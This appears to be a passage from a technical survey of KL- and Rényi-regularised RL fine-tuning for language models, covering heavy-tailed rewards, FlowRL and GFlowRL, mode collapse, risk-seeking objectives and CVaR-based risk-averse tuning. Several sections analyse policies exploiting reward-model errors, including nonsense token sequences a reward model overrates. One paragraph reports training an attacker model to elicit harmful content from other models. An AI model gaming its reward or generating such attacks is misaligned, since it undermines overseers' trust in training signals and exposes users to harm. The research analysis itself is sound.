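With a = 3, the standard deviation is 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 can gain at most 0.43, however it exploits the errors. This limit is useful only if the standard deviation is finite, which for a power law requires a above 2. With a = 1.5, moving probability R^(−3/4) onto rewards above R gives a chi-squared divergence of about 1, whatever the value of R, and raises the mean by at least R^(1/4).

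Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the whole Rényi family of divergences, in which order 1 is KL and order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). At order 2, the best policy under a cap scales each answer's original probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and drops answers below the threshold. An answer 10 units above the threshold gets ten times the boost of an answer 1 unit above it, compared with e⁹, or about 8,100, times the boost under the KL penalty at β = 1. Their guarantee covers tails that are heavier than exponential but not power laws, though the inequality above covers power laws with finite variance.

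The experiment fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards from a small reward model and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. Raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign created heavy tails and preserved the ranking of answers. Under KL, the training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when the policy searched for meaningless token sequences that a reward model overrates, so heavy tails can arise without anyone adding them.

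All the runs used β = 1. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders also penalised more heavily overall. A run with KL and a larger β would have helped to separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength. The stronger reward model is also only a proxy for human judgement.

Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a simpler safeguard. Like a quantilizer, it limits how much more likely any answer can become, in this case to n times its original probability. If rewards are never negative, the mean reward can therefore rise to at most n times its original level.

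### Matching rewards for variety: FlowRL

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sought more varied solutions, because models that learn mathematics by maximising reward tend to settle on one way of solving a problem. FlowRL instead trains the model to match a target proportional to π₀(y) exp(15 r(y)), with rewards rescaled within each group of eight sampled answers. KL-regularised training with β = 1/15 has the same target, so the contrast between matching and maximising is smaller than it sounds. The two methods differ mostly in the training loss, which in FlowRL is the squared gap between each answer's log-probability and its target. The table gives average accuracy in percent, except for the last column, which gives a rating for competitive programming.

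| Training | Maths, 7 billion parameters | Maths, 32 billion | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 887 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 1,208 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 1,314 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 1,403 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 1,549 |

The maths figures are averages over six benchmarks. On AMC 2023, one of the six, FlowRL scored below both PPO and GRPO at both model sizes. GPT-4o-mini rated how varied the solutions to competition problems were, and FlowRL's score was nearly twice PPO's.

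The model probably does not match the advertised distribution. To stabilise training on long answers, Zhu and colleagues divide each log-probability by the answer's length. Setting their loss to zero shows that this multiplies the exponent in the target by the length. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the target favours a right answer over a wrong one by a factor of at least e^30,000 relative to the original model, which is effectively reward maximisation. The target preserves the original model's proportions only among equally good answers of the same length, which may explain the variety.

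*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to FlowRL, removes another part of the design, the extra network that FlowRL trains to estimate ln Z for each prompt. When Liu, Xu and colleagues replaced this network's output with random numbers, average accuracy went from 35.61 to 36.19 percent. In a public log of FlowRL's training, 55 of 421 steps had gradients above a million. GFlowRL replaces the network with the group's own average, and its training was stable on models of up to 235 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 2,048, which is 144 points higher than with FlowRL.

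The test with random numbers is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. If the model trains on its own fresh samples and answers have equal length, adding any constant to the gap for a prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged. The estimate of ln Z then affects only the noise, so the test shows that the network is unnecessary but not whether the target matters.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also trained a model to write prompts that get other models to produce harmful content. It succeeded on the first attempt 82.5 percent of the time on one benchmark and 79.5 percent on another, the best average among the methods compared. Safety testers want such a tool, but the method brings variety to whatever outputs the reward favors, including harmful ones.

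### Why fine-tuned models lose variety

A common measure of variety is pass@k, which *SPS* (2026) defines as the expected best reward among k samples. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30 percent of the time, and training then makes it always solve one and never solve the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.50, but its average pass@16 falls from 0.997 to 0.50. *The Choice of Divergence* describes this pattern as common in models trained on checkable answers.

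Papers disagree about the cause. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the direction of the KL divergence. With the model's distribution first, a model can ignore some of the good answers at little cost. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the same complaint about FlowRL and approximates the opposite direction instead. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. Under π*, the ratio between two answers is

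π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^100. If the rewards are equal, the ratio is the same as in the original model, whatever the value of β. A model that matched this target perfectly would therefore still lack variety. If the original model wrote one correct proof a ninth as often as another, the new model would too.

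Both explanations can be right. If the model can represent the target and training reaches it, both directions of the divergence are zero and only the choice of target matters. If the model can't represent the target, the direction matters too. Dymetman adds that a small β makes this second case worse. In the earlier example with five possible outputs, the near-perfect candidate loses 0.07 of reward through its rejected outputs. Once β is small enough, that loss outweighs any difference in divergence, and the candidate that always repeats one accepted output scores higher.

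GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by raising the reward of good but unusual answers. The two proofs become equally likely if the rarer one gets an extra reward of β ln 9, which is only 0.0022 at β = 0.001. The researchers report more variety with no loss of quality for language models and for a model that designs molecules. The original model has less influence on the choice among good answers, so the trained model gains variety by staying less close to known behaviour.

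### Seeking risk on hard problems

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to improve pass@k with a risk-seeking objective. The idea is that a pre-trained model concentrates on a few approaches, and rewarding rare successes more strongly gets it to try others.

For example, if the model solves a problem with probability q, the optimistic exponential value from earlier is (1/θ) ln(1 − q + q e^θ). At θ = 2, a small increase in q raises this value 6.3 times as much at q = 0.01 as at q = 0.9, so training gives more weight to the hard problem. Maximising pass@16 directly would put nearly all the weight there, because at q = 0.9 the sixteen attempts almost never all fail. According to the paper, an advantage of its risk-seeking objective is that the model keeps learning from easy problems too.

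Because the reward is 1 or 0, a higher success rate q on any single problem is better under every attitude to risk. Risk-seeking changes only how training divides its effort between problems. It is harmless only where a checker can discard the failures. If a model gives a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, about 15 percent of batches of sixteen will contain at least one, and the best answer in the batch doesn't protect a user who sees all sixteen.

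### Guarding against rare harmful answers

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to this problem using two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. To avoid blindness to success, the method follows Greenberg and colleagues in learning from all the answers at first. It needs a separate model for each α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training. Both methods maximise the CVaR of the reward minus the KL term, which guards against the tail while keeping the model close to the original.

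The main tests used a very small model, with 70 million parameters, on three tasks: giving harmless answers, writing non-toxic continuations and writing cheerful film reviews. Liu, Wu and colleagues trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at levels in between. The table gives CVaR at two of those levels, and higher values are better.

| Model | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 / 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 / 0.8 | Cheerfulness, α = 0.2 / 0.8 |
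|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.83 / −2.38 | −0.460 / −0.400 | 0.52 / 0.57 |
| Older method, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 / 8.74 | −0.292 / −0.094 | 0.29 / 0.89 |
| Older method, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 / 9.14 | −0.105 / −0.086 | 0.66 / 0.79 |
| Single adjustable model | 8.54 / 9.19 | −0.105 / −0.083 | 0.67 / 0.90 |

The two versions of the older method are almost equally toxic at α = 0.8, but in the worst fifth of answers the less cautious one is nearly three times as toxic as the other. Most of that difference would not show up in average scores. Caution apparently did not hurt performance on the first two tasks but reduced cheerfulness somewhat on the third, though the cheerfulness scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. The single model did about as well as a separate model for each level.

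The scores come from the same kind of reward or cost model that guided the training, so they can't reveal errors in that model. As a partial check, Liu, Wu and colleagues had another language model rate the answers. It chose the separately trained models over the adjustable one on harmlessness 52.5 to 56.4 percent of the time, and it chose the adjustable model over the original by a wide margin.

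None of these tests involves a very rare harm. The smallest training level is α = 0.1, at which a harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000 gets at most 1/1,000 of the weight. The objective also computes CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. If a model is harmless on 99 prompts and always harmful on the hundredth, that prompt gets at most 1 percent of the weight, whatever the value of α.
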